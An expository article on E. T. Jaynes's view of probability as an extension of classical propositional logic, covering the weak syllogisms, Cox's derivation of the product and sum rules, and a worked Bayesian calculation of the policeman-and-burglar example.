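# Jaynes's logic of plausible reasoning as an extension of classical propositional logic

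## What does classical logic leave undecided, and what did Jaynes propose?

Classical propositional logic studies how the truth of compound statements depends on the truth of the simple statements inside them. Given some premises, a reasoner can use it to find which conclusions must be true and which must be false, but most conclusions that people care about belong to neither group. The American physicist E. T. Jaynes, in *Probability Theory* (2003), proposed to extend the logic to these remaining cases by giving each conclusion a degree of plausibility. He argued that any system for combining these degrees has to follow the ordinary rules of probability if it meets a few conditions of rationality and consistency. On this view, probability theory is part of logic and applies wherever information is incomplete, even when no sampling or random process is involved.

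### Truth assignments and the three verdicts

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false, whether or not anyone can find out which. In section 1.4 Jaynes gives "Beethoven and Berlioz never met" as an example, although probably nobody can settle it now. He excludes, at least to begin with, the claim that Beethoven's music keeps up its quality better than Berlioz's, which is too vague to be simply true or false.

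Letters such as A and B stand for propositions, and connectives combine them into compound propositions: ¬A (not A), A ∧ B (both), A ∨ B (at least one of the two) and A → B (if A then B). A truth assignment gives every letter the value true or false. There are 2ⁿ possible truth assignments for n letters, so two letters have four. The table below uses an example from Jaynes's section 1.1, where A is "it will start to rain by 10 am" and B is "the sky will cloud over before 10 am".

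| A | B | ¬A | A ∧ B | A ∨ B | A → B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | true | false | false | true |

In the last column, A → B is false only where A is true and B is false, so it is true on every dry morning, with or without clouds. Jaynes warns in section 1.5 that this is a much weaker claim than the everyday word "implies" suggests. The formal conditional only rules out rain without clouds, and does not mean that anyone could deduce B from A alone.

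*From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (Van Horn, 2017) uses the standard definitions of satisfiability and logical consequence. A proposition is satisfiable if at least one truth assignment makes it true. A is a logical consequence of X, written X ⊨ A, if every truth assignment that makes X true also makes A true. Van Horn calls X the premise and A the query. The premise contains everything the reasoner takes as known, including both background knowledge and new evidence.

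Suppose the premise contains A → B and one observed fact. The fact rules out some truth assignments, and classical logic settles a proposition only if it has the same truth value in all the remaining ones.

| Premise X | Truth assignments left | Query | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A → B) ∧ A | rain and clouds | B | entailed, X ⊨ B |
| (A → B) ∧ ¬B | no rain, no clouds | A | refuted, X ⊨ ¬A |
| (A → B) ∧ B | rain and clouds; clouds only | A | undecided |
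| (A → B) ∧ ¬A | clouds only; no rain, no clouds | B | undecided |

When someone sees clouds, it may or may not rain, and propositional logic gives no reason to expect one more than the other. This kind of uncertainty is normal outside mathematics. Swanson (2025), in *The Principles of Probability*, gives the example of a courtroom, where the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. If the law required certainty, every defendant would go free. Successful experiments likewise support physical laws without proving them.

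No truth assignment makes a contradictory premise such as A ∧ ¬A true, so the definition of consequence holds trivially for any query, and the premise entails both B and ¬B. In section 1.7, Jaynes declines to define plausibilities on contradictory premises.

### The policeman and the weak syllogisms

Jaynes opens his book with a policeman who hears a burglar alarm on a dark, empty street and sees that a jeweller's window is broken. A masked man climbs out through the hole with a bag full of jewellery, and the policeman concludes at once that he is dishonest. This conclusion does not follow from what the policeman saw. Perhaps the man owns the shop, was walking home from a masquerade party without his key when a passing lorry threw a stone through the window, and is rescuing his own stock. Since this story is consistent with the evidence, classical logic leaves the man's honesty undecided,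 yet hardly anyone would call the policeman's reasoning bad.

To locate the difference, Jaynes lists five patterns of argument. The two strong syllogisms, which he traces to Aristotle, settle their conclusions:

- If A then B, and A is true; so B is true. Rain is on its way, so there will be clouds.
- If A then B, and B is false; so A is false. The sky stays clear, so there will be no rain.

The three weak syllogisms only shift the plausibility of theirs:

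- If A then B, and B is true; so A becomes more plausible. Clouds have gathered, so rain is more plausible than before.
- If A then B, and A is false; so B becomes less plausible. There will be no rain, which removes one of the possible reasons for clouds.
- If A makes B more plausible, and B is true; so A becomes more plausible.

The argument from clouds to rain follows what the mathematician George Pólya called the "fundamental inductive pattern". Swanson illustrates it with relativity theory, which implies something about the orbit of Mercury. When astronomers confirm the implication, the theory becomes more plausible. The policeman's argument comes close to certainty, even though it has the last and weakest form on the list. A man's dishonesty does not entail that he will crawl out of a shop window with a bag of jewels, but only makes this more plausible.

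The form of a weak syllogism determines whether a plausibility rises or falls, but not by how much. Dark clouds at 9:45 make rain more plausible than pale ones do, though the syllogism is the same. The amount also depends on what the reasoner already knew. Jaynes asks what would happen if every policeman met a scene like the one with the masked man several times a night, and the man always turned out to be innocent. Policemen would soon learn to ignore such scenes because their background knowledge had changed, even though the evidence was the same.

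"If A then B" states a logical connection, not a causal one. In the weather example, rain at 10 am implies clouds at 9:45 but does not cause them. Clouds cause rain, but inferring rain from clouds is uncertain, while inferring clouds from rain is certain, even though the clouds come first. Jaynes also takes a formal objection to the causal reading from Herbert Simon and Nicholas Rescher. "If A then B" implies "if not B then not A", but "A causes B" does not imply that the absence of B causes the absence of A.

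The same separation holds for degrees of plausibility, as Jaynes shows in *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990) with a calculation about random counts. Suppose a detector registers particles independently at a steady average rate for two minutes, and an observer wants to know how many it registered in the first minute. The rate is the only physical influence on that number. If the observer learns that the two-minute total was ten, each count is equally likely to have come from either minute, so the expected number for the first minute is five, whether or not the observer knows the rate. The total gives the observer information about the first minute even though it was not complete until later and had no physical effect on that minute.

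### Plausibility given a premise

Jaynes argues in section 1.5 that "weak" is a misleading name. When A is known to be false, or B is known to be true, a deductive reasoner can infer nothing about the other proposition from the conditional A → B. These are exactly the cases in which the weak syllogisms provide further information, so he regards a theory built on them as an extension of logic.

The extension adds one new expression, A | X (read "A given X"), which stands for the plausibility of the query A on the premise X. Van Horn, paraphrasing the physicist Richard Cox, describes it as the reasonable credibility of A when X is known to be true. A | X takes the value that means "certainly true" if X ⊨ A, the value that means "certainly false" if X ⊨ ¬A, and some value in between if X entails neither. The use of numbers between 0 and 1 for these values is a result of the theory, not an assumption.

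B | A is a value assigned to a pair of propositions, whereas A → B is itself a proposition, true or false under each truth assignment. The bar is therefore not another connective. On a dry morning, A → B is true simply because A is false, but that doesn't determine how plausible clouds would be if rain were coming.

In Van Horn's die example, the premise is that exactly one of six outcomes occurs. The query "the outcome is 2" is undecided because it is true in only one of the six truth assignments that satisfy the premise. Adding to the premise that the outcome is odd refutes "2" but leaves "1 or 2" undecided, with an intermediate plausibility. The plausibility function, which returns these values, takes only the query and the premise as inputs. Van Horn compares it to a computer function that receives two strings of symbols and has no other access to the world. The policeman's experience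 with burglars can affect the result only if it is part of the premise X.

In Jaynes's theory, every proposition is still either true or false, and an intermediate plausibility is not a third truth value. The masked man is either dishonest or not, and the plausibility measures how far the policeman's information supports one answer over the other. The masked man reasons about the same proposition A, but his information X is different and includes a premise that settles the question. Other descriptions do treat intermediate values as truth values. *Probability and Statistical Inference* describes the work of Laplace, Cox and Jaynes as extending logic to truth values between true and false. Nils Nilsson's probabilistic logic, which *Probabilistic Logic* (2011) quotes, goes further and identifies the truth value of a sentence with its probability.

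In *Fuzzy logic and probability*, Hájek, Godo and Esteva (2013) distinguish degrees of truth from degrees of belief. Fuzzy logic deals with vague propositions, such as "this man is tall", which can be more or less true. Probability measures belief in sharp propositions. Degrees of truth can be truth-functional, meaning that the degree of A ∧ B depends only on the degrees of A and of B, but plausibilities cannot. Suppose A is "the coin landed heads" and the premise favours neither side, so that A and ¬A are equally plausible. If plausibilities were truth-functional, A ∧ A and A ∧ ¬A would be equally plausible too. But A ∧ A is equivalent to A, which is possible, while A ∧ ¬A is impossible.

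*Probabilistic Logic* does obtain a truth-functional system, but only by making the truth value of a sentence a pair consisting of its probability and a record of the truth assignments under which it is true. The record is necessary because probabilities alone are not truth-functional, which supports the point that Hájek and his colleagues make.

Jaynes used the term "mind projection fallacy" for the habit of treating a state of information as a feature of the world. He saw it in quantum theory and in statisticians' talk of "random" variables and processes. In his view, someone who calls an event random is usually reporting that they do not know its causes.

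### From Laplace to the book of 2003

The wish for a logic of probability is much older than Jaynes, and Swanson traces it to Leibniz in the seventeenth century. Laplace called the theory of probability good sense reduced to calculation, a remark Jaynes cites in *How Does the Brain Do Plausible Reasoning?* George Boole, whose algebra underlies the truth table above, treated logic and probability together in his *Laws of Thought* of 1854. Jaynes notes that Boole mistakenly treated two different propositions as the same one in that book, and that Boole published a revised theory three years later.

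Keynes gave the logical view its best-known modern form in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), and Jaynes took the vertical bar notation from him and Cox. Frank Ramsey, a critic, summarised Keynes's starting point in *Truth and Probability*: people make probable inferences and claim objective validity for them. Keynes had to assume that such inferences obey the rules of probability. Cox's 1946 article in the *American Journal of Physics* instead derived the rules by Boolean algebra from axioms for reasonable expectation. Cox (1961) expanded the article into a short book, *The Algebra of Probable Inference*.

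In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), Pólya showed that mathematicians constantly rely on weak syllogisms when looking for a theorem, and turn to strict deduction when they prove it. His rules gave the direction in which evidence changes a conjecture's plausibility, but not the amount, and he thought they resembled probability theory only in this qualitative way. Jaynes saw that Cox's theorems supplied the amounts. He began lecturing on Pólya's and Cox's ideas together at Stanford in 1956, and the Socony-Mobil Oil Company printed some of the material in 1958.

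Jaynes expanded his lectures for four decades but had not finished the resulting book, *Probability Theory*, when he died on 30 April 1998. His editor, Larry Bretthorst, explains in the foreword that he did not write the missing chapters because readers would have been unable to tell his work from Jaynes's. Jaynes acknowledges in the preface that little of the mathematics was new, since Bernoulli and Laplace had already used the same rules. He presents these rules as general principles of logic, which need no mention of chance or random variables.

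### What the robot is for

In section 1.4, Jaynes invents a robot whose designers decide how it reasons, which keeps the argument away from disputes about the human mind. They give it propositions and evidence, and it assigns plausibilities by following definite rules, which they derive from a short list of desirable properties that Jaynes calls desiderata. Rules this explicit can be programmed, but the robot's main purpose is to limit the question to how one should reason. Jaynes says outright that his topic is the normative principles of logic, not psychology. Experiments in which people misjudge probabilities therefore do not count against the theory, any more than errors in sums count against arithmetic. His proposed test is whether a rational person who noticed that they were violating one of the desiderata would want to revise their thinking.

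The robot is also simpler than a person. In Section 1.8, Jaynes notes that people judge a proposition in many ways at once, as plausible, welcome, important or amusing, whereas the robot judges only its plausibility.

Human intuition helps to choose Jaynes's rules, even though they are norms and do not describe how people actually reason. In an early Stanford paper, Jaynes started from human brains, on the grounds that they already follow fairly definite methods for judging plausibility. One of the robot's desiderata is still qualitative agreement with common sense. In the preface to the 1996 draft of the book, Jaynes reports that the equations reproduce familiar human behaviour. For instance, the same information can drive two people's opinions further apart, although both reason consistently. Jaynes leaves readers free to compare the robot's reasoning with their own and, if they find no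 resemblance, to reject the robot and design another.

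## How do Jaynes's conditions lead to the rules of probability?

Jaynes states the conditions his robot should meet in section 1.7. He calls them "desiderata" rather than "axioms" because they are design goals, not claims that something is true. Whether a robot could meet all of them, and whether it could do so in more than one way, are mathematical questions.

| Label | Condition | Where Jaynes uses it |
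|---|---|---|
| I | Real numbers represent degrees of plausibility. | Product and sum rules |
| II | The robot's reasoning agrees qualitatively with common sense. | Product and sum rules |
| IIIa | If the robot can reach a conclusion in several ways, they all give the same result. | Product and sum rules |
| IIIb | The robot takes account of all its relevant evidence and does not arbitrarily ignore any. | Starting numbers |
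| IIIc | The robot gives equivalent states of knowledge equivalent plausibilities. | Starting numbers |

The rules of probability follow from conditions I, II and IIIa alone. Jaynes calls these conditions "structural" because they concern the inner workings of the robot. IIIb and IIIc are "interface" conditions, which connect the robot to the information it receives.

Jaynes also makes some smaller assumptions. By convention, a higher number means a higher plausibility. An infinitesimal increase in plausibility corresponds to an infinitesimal increase in the number. Propositions that must have the same truth value are equally plausible, which Jaynes considers the most primitive axiom.

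The derivation uses only a few specific consequences of Desideratum II, which itself sounds vague. For example, suppose a new forecast makes rain more plausible without changing how plausible a flood would be if it rained. Then "no rain" must become less plausible, and "rain and a flood" must not become less plausible.

Following Cox, Jaynes treats the rule for combining plausibilities as an unknown function and requires it to give the same answer however the robot organises its calculation. Only one function meets this requirement, apart from the choice of scale.

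### What the plausibility of "A and B" depends on

Suppose the robot has to judge A ∧ B on the premise X. In section 2.1, Jaynes splits this judgement into two steps. The robot first judges whether B is true, which requires B | X. It then takes B as given and judges whether A is true, which requires A | B ∧ X. If B is false, then A ∧ B is false regardless of A, so the plausibility of A matters only in the case where B is true. Once the robot has these two values, A | X would tell it nothing more about A ∧ B. Plausibilities that leave out X, such as A | B, are irrelevant too. A robot that knows the earth is round can judge questions of cosmology without considering what it would think if it didn't know this. The rule therefore has the form

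(A ∧ B | X) = F[(B | X), (A | B ∧ X)]

where F is an unknown function. The robot could equally well start with A, and desideratum IIIa requires the same result either way.

Jaynes uses an example about eyes to show that the plausibility of A ∧ B given X cannot depend on A | X and B | X alone. It is quite plausible that the next person you meet has blue eyes, quite plausible that the same person has black hair, and reasonably plausible that both are true. It is also quite plausible that the person's left eye is blue, and quite plausible that their right eye is brown, but extremely implausible that both are true. If the separate plausibilities are the same in the two cases, a rule that uses only them has to give the same answer for both pairs. The pairs differ in A | B ∧ X. Learning that someone has black hair hardly affects the plausibility of blue eyes, whereas learning that the right eye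 is brown almost rules out a blue left eye.

This is the failure of truth-functionality seen earlier with the coin, where A and ¬A were equally plausible. *Constructing a logic of plausible inference* (Van Horn, 2003) shows that the failure is hard to avoid. As A becomes more plausible, ¬A becomes less plausible, so at some intermediate value the two are equal and the argument about the coin applies. A designer could keep a truth-functional rule only by making it discontinuous and never allowing a proposition to be exactly as plausible as its negation. Even then, the robot would sometimes judge that two unrelated propositions could not both be true, although each was possible.

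Other combinations of inputs fail in similar ways. For example, the robot might use A | B ∧ X and B | A ∧ X. When A and B are the same proposition, both inputs are certainty, however plausible A is given X. F would then have to return different outputs for the same inputs.

The engineer Myron Tribus checked all eleven ways of choosing two or more inputs from the four available values. According to Jaynes, Tribus found that only the two forms above, starting with B or with A, never violate common sense. Van Horn, however, treats forms that differ only by exchanging A and B as the same, and finds that four remain. All four use B | X and A | B ∧ X, and three add further inputs. Van Horn admits there is no completely compelling reason to choose among them, and chooses the one with the fewest inputs because it is the simplest. He knows of no controversy over this choice.

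### One conjunction, calculated in two ways

Desideratum IIIa now restricts F. Suppose the robot wants the plausibility of A ∧ B ∧ C on the premise X. It will need three values:

- x = C | X
- y = B | C ∧ X
- z = A | B ∧ C ∧ X

The robot can first treat B ∧ C as a single proposition. Its plausibility is F(x, y), and combining this with z gives F[F(x, y), z]. Alternatively, it can treat A ∧ B as a single proposition. Given C, the plausibility of A ∧ B is F(y, z), and combining x with this gives F[x, F(y, z)]. Since (A ∧ B) ∧ C and A ∧ (B ∧ C) are the same proposition, the results must agree:

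F[F(x, y), z] = F[x, F(y, z)]

Mathematicians call this the associativity equation, which dates back to work by Niels Henrik Abel in 1826. Multiplication satisfies it, since (xy)z = x(yz), but averaging does not. If x is 1 and both y and z are 0, averaging x with y first gives 1/4, while averaging y with z first gives 1/2. A robot that averaged plausibilities would give different answers to the same question depending on where it put the brackets.

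The equation also has useless solutions, such as constant functions, which Desideratum II excludes. If B becomes more plausible while A | B ∧ X stays the same, then A ∧ B must become more plausible, unless A is impossible given B. The same holds when A | B ∧ X rises and B | X stays the same. F is therefore strictly increasing in both arguments, except where one of them represents impossibility. F must also be continuous, or a tiny change in the plausibility of B could make the plausibility of A ∧ B jump.

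In section 1.7, Jaynes says only that the conjunction cannot become less plausible, and he adds the strict condition in section 2.1. If F only had to be non-decreasing, it could return the smaller of its two inputs, min(x, y), which is associative and continuous. *The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) shows that this rule leads to possibility theory, a rival system for handling uncertainty. The strict condition excludes the minimum. If B | X rises from 0.6 to 0.7 while A | B ∧ X stays at 0.5, the minimum stays at 0.5, so the robot would regard A ∧ B as no more plausible than before.

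### Why the rule has to be multiplication

The associativity equation is so restrictive because it makes repeated combination unambiguous. If some plausibility c between impossibility and certainty is repeatedly combined with itself using F, the result depends only on the number of copies of c, because the brackets make no difference. Labelling c as 1/2, the result for two copies as 1/4, the result for three as 1/8, and so on turns F into multiplication of the labels. For example, combining the results for two and three copies gives the result for five, and 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32. Continuity and strict monotonicity allow the values in between to be labelled too. For instance, some plausibility combined with itself gives c, so its label is the square root of 1/2.

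Cox proved the result with calculus, and Jaynes reproduces his proof. Below, F₁ and F₂ are the derivatives of F with respect to its first and second arguments.

1. Write u = F(x, y) and v = F(y, z). The associativity equation becomes F(x, v) = F(u, z).
2. Differentiate with respect to x, which gives F₁(x, v) = F₁(u, z) F₁(x, y). Then differentiate with respect to y, which gives F₂(x, v) F₁(y, z) = F₁(u, z) F₂(x, y).
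3. Divide the y equation by the x equation, and write G for the ratio F₂/F₁. The result is G(x, v) F₁(y, z) = G(x, y). The right side does not contain z, so the left side cannot depend on z either.
4. Multiply both sides by G(y, z) to get G(x, v) F₂(y, z) = G(x, y) G(y, z). The derivative of this left side with respect to y equals the derivative of the left side in step 3 with respect to z, which is zero. So the product G(x, y) G(y, z) does not depend on y. This is possible only if G(x, y) = r H(x)/H(y), for some constant r and some function H.
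5. Put this back into the earlier equations. They give dv/H(v) = dy/H(y) + r dz/H(z).
6. Integrate and take exponentials, defining w(x) as the exponential of the integral of dx/H(x). The result is w(v) = w(y) w(z)ʳ.
7. Apply this formula to both sides of the associativity equation. One side contains w(z) to the power r², and the other contains w(z) to the power r, so r must be 1.

Since v is F(y, z), the final result, written with x and y as the arguments, is

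w[F(x, y)] = w(x) w(y)

Step 3 uses strict monotonicity to ensure that F₁ is not zero and that G is positive. H therefore never changes sign, so w always rises or always falls, and different plausibilities keep different values. Step 2 relies on differentiability, and step 4 uses second derivatives. The mathematician János Aczél later showed that continuity and strict monotonicity are enough, without any derivatives. His proof takes up eleven pages of his 1966 book on functional equations. Van Horn bases his version of Cox's theorem on Aczél's result. He also notes that Cox's original 1946 article never lists strict monotonicity as a requirement, although its proof depends on it.

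If w(A | X) stands for the rescaled plausibility of A on the premise X, the product rule is

w(A ∧ B | X) = w(B | X) w(A | B ∧ X) = w(A | X) w(B | A ∧ X)

The product rule is also sufficient for this kind of consistency. Jaynes points out that there are an enormous number of ways to break up a conjunction of seven propositions, and they all give the same value under the rule.

The values for certainty and impossibility follow from special cases of the product rule. If X makes A certain, then given X, A ∧ B is true exactly when B is. The product rule becomes w(B | X) = w(A | X) w(B | X) for every B, so certainty must have the value 1. If X makes A impossible, then A ∧ B is impossible too, and the rule becomes w(A | X) = w(A | X) w(B | X) for every B, which holds only if w(A | X) is 0 or infinity. Jaynes chooses 0, since anyone who started with infinity could switch to 1/w without changing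 the content.

### The rule for "not"

In section 2.2, Jaynes assumes that the plausibility of ¬A depends only on that of A. This assumption does not hold in theories that describe uncertainty with two numbers. On the new scale, it means that w(¬A | X) = S[w(A | X)] for some function S. Common sense requires S to be continuous and decreasing, with S(0) = 1 and S(1) = 0. Many functions meet these conditions, including 1 − x, √(1 − x²) and (1 − x)/(1 + x).

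The product rule eliminates most of them. The plausibility of A ∧ B equals w(A | X) w(B | A ∧ X), and S gives the last factor from the plausibility of ¬B:

w(A ∧ B | X) = w(A | X) S[w(¬B | A ∧ X)] = w(A | X) S[w(A ∧ ¬B | X) / w(A | X)]

Exchanging A and B must leave the result the same, because A ∧ B and B ∧ A are the same proposition. Jaynes then considers the case in which ¬B entails A. Here A ∧ ¬B is simply ¬B, and B ∧ ¬A is simply ¬A. With x = w(A | X) and y = w(B | X), the condition becomes

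x S[S(y)/x] = y S[S(x)/y]

Setting y = 1 gives S[S(x)] = x, so negating a proposition twice restores its original plausibility. The function (1 − x)/(1 + x) satisfies this condition but not the full equation. With x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, the left side is about 0.329 and the right side about 0.318. A robot that used this function would reach two different plausibilities for the same conjunction.

To find the functions that do work, Jaynes looks at the case where ¬B is almost as plausible as A. Then A ∧ B is almost impossible, both sides of the equation approach zero, and they have to do so at the same rate. Let S(x)/y = 1 − δ, where δ is very small. To a first approximation, S(y)/x is then 1 − kδ, where k = −S(x)/[x S′(x)] and S′ is the derivative of S. The equation now requires the ratio S(1 − kδ)/S(1 − δ) to approach S(x)/x as δ shrinks. Since this has to hold for a whole range of values of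 x, S(1 − δ) must shrink like some power of δ, say δᵇ. It follows that S(x)/x = kᵇ. With m = 1/b, this rearranges to a differential equation:

Sᵐ⁻¹ dS + xᵐ⁻¹ dx = 0

Its only solution with S(0) = 1 is

S(x) = (1 − xᵐ)^(1/m)

where m is some positive number. The condition S(1) = 0 holds automatically.

Jaynes assumes that S is differentiable, and Cox originally assumed that it is twice differentiable. Aczél again obtained the result without assuming differentiability. Jaynes considers the assumption harmless, because he would have rejected the theory as contrary to common sense if it had led to nondifferentiable functions.

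The solution means that w(A | X)ᵐ + w(¬A | X)ᵐ = 1. If m is 2, for example, a proposition with the value 0.6 has a negation with the value 0.8, and the squares 0.36 and 0.64 add up to 1. This suggests storing the powers instead of the original values. Let P(A | X) = w(A | X)ᵐ. The product rule still holds after this change, because the power of a product is the product of the powers, and m disappears from both rules:

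P(A ∧ B | X) = P(A | X) P(B | A ∧ X)

P(A | X) + P(¬A | X) = 1

These are the product and sum rules of probability theory. Van Horn derives them slightly differently. Because S is continuous and decreasing, it leaves exactly one value unchanged, and he chooses the power that turns this value into 1/2. He then uses the logician Jeff Paris's proof that S(x) must be 1 − x on the resulting scale.

### The freedom to choose another scale

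The derivation doesn't show that a robot must store probabilities. It could store odds, as a bookmaker does, where odds of x correspond to a probability of x/(1 + x). Even odds are 1, impossibility is 0 and certainty is infinite. To negate a proposition, the robot would take the reciprocal of its odds. Its rule for "and" would be

F(x, y) = xy/(1 + x + y)

For two fair coin tosses, the odds of heads on the first toss are 1, and so are the odds of heads on the second given heads on the first. The formula gives odds of 1/3 for two heads, which is a probability of 1/4. Although this F is not itself multiplication, it satisfies the associativity equation, and w(x) = x/(1 + x) turns it into multiplication. A robot that used odds would draw the same conclusions as one that used probabilities.

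In section 2.4, Jaynes compares probability to the Kelvin scale. Many other scales would put temperatures in the same order, but physicists use Kelvin's because the laws of thermodynamics are simplest on it. Similarly, Jaynes uses "probability" only for numbers on the scale where the product and sum rules hold. The plausibilities he started with could be any increasing function of these numbers, so he no longer needs them.

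### Why two rules cover every formula

The rules so far deal with "and" and "not". A rule for "or" follows because A ∨ B is false exactly when A and B are both false:

1. The sum rule gives P(A ∨ B | X) = 1 − P(¬A ∧ ¬B | X).
2. The product rule turns this into 1 − P(¬A | X) P(¬B | ¬A ∧ X).
3. The sum rule replaces the last factor with 1 − P(B | ¬A ∧ X), and multiplying out gives P(A | X) + P(¬A ∧ B | X).
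4. By the product and sum rules again, P(¬A ∧ B | X) = P(B | X) [1 − P(A | B ∧ X)], which equals P(B | X) − P(A ∧ B | X).

The result is

P(A ∨ B | X) = P(A | X) + P(B | X) − P(A ∧ B | X)

If A and B cannot both be true, the last term is zero and the probabilities add. Textbooks usually take this addition rule as an axiom, but Jaynes derives it from conditions of consistency.

The same procedure works for any formula, because "and" and "not" can express all the other connectives. For example, A → B is ¬(A ∧ ¬B), so its probability is 1 − P(A ∧ ¬B | X). Jaynes gives a general method in section 1.6. Each truth assignment has a basic conjunction that is true under it alone, and any formula that is not a contradiction is equivalent to an "or" of some of these conjunctions. No two of them can be true together, so the probability of the formula is the sum of the probabilities of the conjunctions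 in its "or".

In the weather example, A was rain and B was clouds. Suppose the premise gives the following probabilities:

| Basic conjunction | Probability |
|---|---|
| A ∧ B (rain and clouds) | 0.2 |
| A ∧ ¬B (rain, no clouds) | 0 |
| ¬A ∧ B (clouds only) | 0.3 |
| ¬A ∧ ¬B (neither) | 0.5 |

The probability of clouds is then 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. "Either both rain and clouds occur or neither does" has probability 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. With four letters, 16 basic conjunctions determine the probabilities of all 65,536 propositions that differ in their truth tables. Jaynes says most real problems need far less, since a few basic conjunctions may be enough for the propositions of interest.

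### What the derivation proves

According to Jaynes, any rules that represent plausibility by real numbers but differ in content from the rules of probability must either produce inconsistencies or violate another of his desiderata. A robot could still use odds, because its rules would not differ in content. A robot that averages plausibilities violates desideratum IIIa, and one that takes the minimum violates the strict form of desideratum II.

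The argument also needs the associativity equation to hold for enough different values of x, y and z, and a problem with only a few propositions may not supply them. For this reason, Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, call Jaynes's proof incorrect as written and offer a repaired version.

The derivation shows that no rules other than those of probability could satisfy the desiderata, but it does not prove that the rules of probability are themselves consistent. If they were inconsistent, two valid calculations could, for instance, give the same proposition probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 on the same premise. Jaynes discusses this in section 2.6 in connection with Gödel's theorem, which he summarises as the result that no mathematical system can prove its own consistency. He considers it an open question whether the rules could be proved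 consistent using principles from outside probability theory.

Van Horn answers that ordinary set-theoretic probability shows that the requirements do not contradict one another. For any finite set of letters, we can show this by giving every truth assignment a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. We then define P(A | X) as the total weight of the assignments that make both A and X true, divided by the total weight of those that make X true. Both rules then follow by arithmetic, so no valid use of them can lead to both 1/3 and 2/3. For infinite cases, Terenin and Draper use a similar model in which propositions correspond to parts of the interval from 0 to 1 and probabilities to their relative lengths. These arguments assume that ordinary mathematics is consistent, as does the rest of the derivation.

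The rules also don't supply a starting probability for an undecided proposition; they only restrict how probabilities relate to one another. If P(A | X) is 0.7 and P(B | X) is 0.8, then P(A ∧ B | X) must lie between 0.5 and 0.7, and P(A ∨ B | X) between 0.8 and 1. The product and sum rules don't determine the initial values of 0.7 and 0.8, or which value in each range is right. For a coin toss, probabilities of 0.9 for heads and 0.1 for tails satisfy both rules, as do equal probabilities. To choose between them, the robot needs the information in its premise and the remaining desiderata, especially IIIc.

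## How does the calculus contain deduction, and what does it add?

The product and sum rules determine the probability of any proposition that the premise entails or refutes. In these cases the rules have to agree with classical logic, and Jaynes checks in section 2.3 that they do. He then derives the weak syllogisms from the product rule, which also gives the size of each change in plausibility.

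### Deduction as the case of certainty

Let the premise X contain the conditional A → B, perhaps along with other background knowledge. Dividing the product rule by P(A | X) gives

P(B | A ∧ X) = P(A ∧ B | X) / P(A | X)

X rules out A without B, so given X, A ∧ B is true exactly when A is. The two are equally probable and the ratio is 1. A robot that learns A becomes certain of B, which is the first strong syllogism. For the second, the robot learns ¬B instead:

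P(A | ¬B ∧ X) = P(A ∧ ¬B | X) / P(¬B | X)

The numerator is now 0, so A is certainly false. In the weather example, rain with clouds had probability 0.2, clouds without rain 0.3, and neither 0.5. The probability of clouds given rain is 0.2/0.2 = 1, and the probability of rain given a clear sky is 0/0.5 = 0.

The agreement extends to every argument in propositional logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) reports Hugues Leblanc's definition of a probabilistically valid argument as one whose conclusion has probability 1 whenever all its premises do. These are exactly the classically valid arguments, so introducing probabilities neither removes deductions nor adds new ones. If the premises entail the conclusion, the conclusion is at least as probable as their conjunction, which has probability 1 when every premise does. If they don't, some truth assignment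 makes the premises true and the conclusion false. That assignment is also a probability distribution, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so it gives the premises probability 1 and the conclusion probability 0.

### How far a weak syllogism moves a plausibility

The product rule gives the probability of A ∧ B in two ways, starting with A or with B. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by P(B | X) gives

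P(A | B ∧ X) = P(A | X) · P(B | A ∧ X) / P(B | X)

The robot uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability of A when it learns B. It multiplies the old probability of A by the probability of B if A is true, then divides by the overall probability of B.

Suppose X again contains A → B. Then P(B | A ∧ X) is 1, and the factor is 1/P(B | X), which can't be less than 1. This is the first weak syllogism, in which learning that B is true makes A more plausible. Clouds had probability 0.5, so seeing them doubles the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.4. The less the robot expected B, the more the probability of A rises. If a theory predicts something with a prior probability of 0.9, the theory's probability rises by only a ninth when the prediction comes true. If the prediction had a prior probability of 0.01, the theory would become a hundred times as probable.

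Strictly, the rules show only that A becomes no less plausible. Its probability stays the same if B was already certain, since the robot then learns nothing new, or if A already had probability 0, since multiplying 0 by any factor gives 0.

In the second weak syllogism the robot learns that A is false, and B becomes less plausible. The same formula, with ¬A as the new information, gives

P(B | ¬A ∧ X) = P(B | X) · P(¬A | B ∧ X) / P(¬A | X)

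Learning B can't make A less probable, so it can't make ¬A more probable, which means the last fraction is at most 1. If the robot learns that it won't rain, the probability of clouds falls from 0.5 to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The exceptions are the same as before, so "less plausible" here means "no more plausible".

The third weak syllogism starts from "if A is true, then B becomes more plausible". *Jaynes and Cox* (Henderson, 2012) gives the example of a man in handcuffs and an orange jumpsuit. An escaped prisoner would plausibly dress like this, so the man has plausibly escaped from prison. This premise is a comparison between two probabilities, P(B | A ∧ X) > P(B | X), rather than a proposition that the robot could add to X, as it could with A → B. The factor in Bayes' theorem is then greater than 1, so learning B makes A strictly more probable unless A had probability 0. The syllogism that looks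 weakest is the only one of the three with a strict conclusion, because its premise implies that B wasn't certain.

Deductions can be chained without loss, because if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. Jaynes remarks in section 1.1 that conclusions become less reliable when weak syllogisms follow one another. A chain of them can even get the direction of a change in probability wrong. When someone rolls a die, "the outcome is 2" makes "the outcome is at most 3" more probable, and "at most 3" makes "1 or 3" more probable, but a 2 rules out "1 or 3". A robot that tracked only the directions of these changes could go badly wrong, which is one reason it needs the amounts.

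### The policeman's conclusion in numbers

Let A be "the man is dishonest", and let B be everything the policeman saw the man do. Suppose that on the policeman's background knowledge X:

- P(A | X) = 0.01
- P(B | A ∧ X) = 0.05
- P(B | ¬A ∧ X) = 0.000001

So even a dishonest man would behave like this only one time in twenty, but an honest man would do so only one time in a million. B can be true either together with A or together with ¬A, and adding the two cases gives

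P(B | X) = 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.000001 = 0.00050099

Bayes' theorem then gives

P(A | B ∧ X) = 0.01 × 0.05 / 0.00050099 ≈ 0.998

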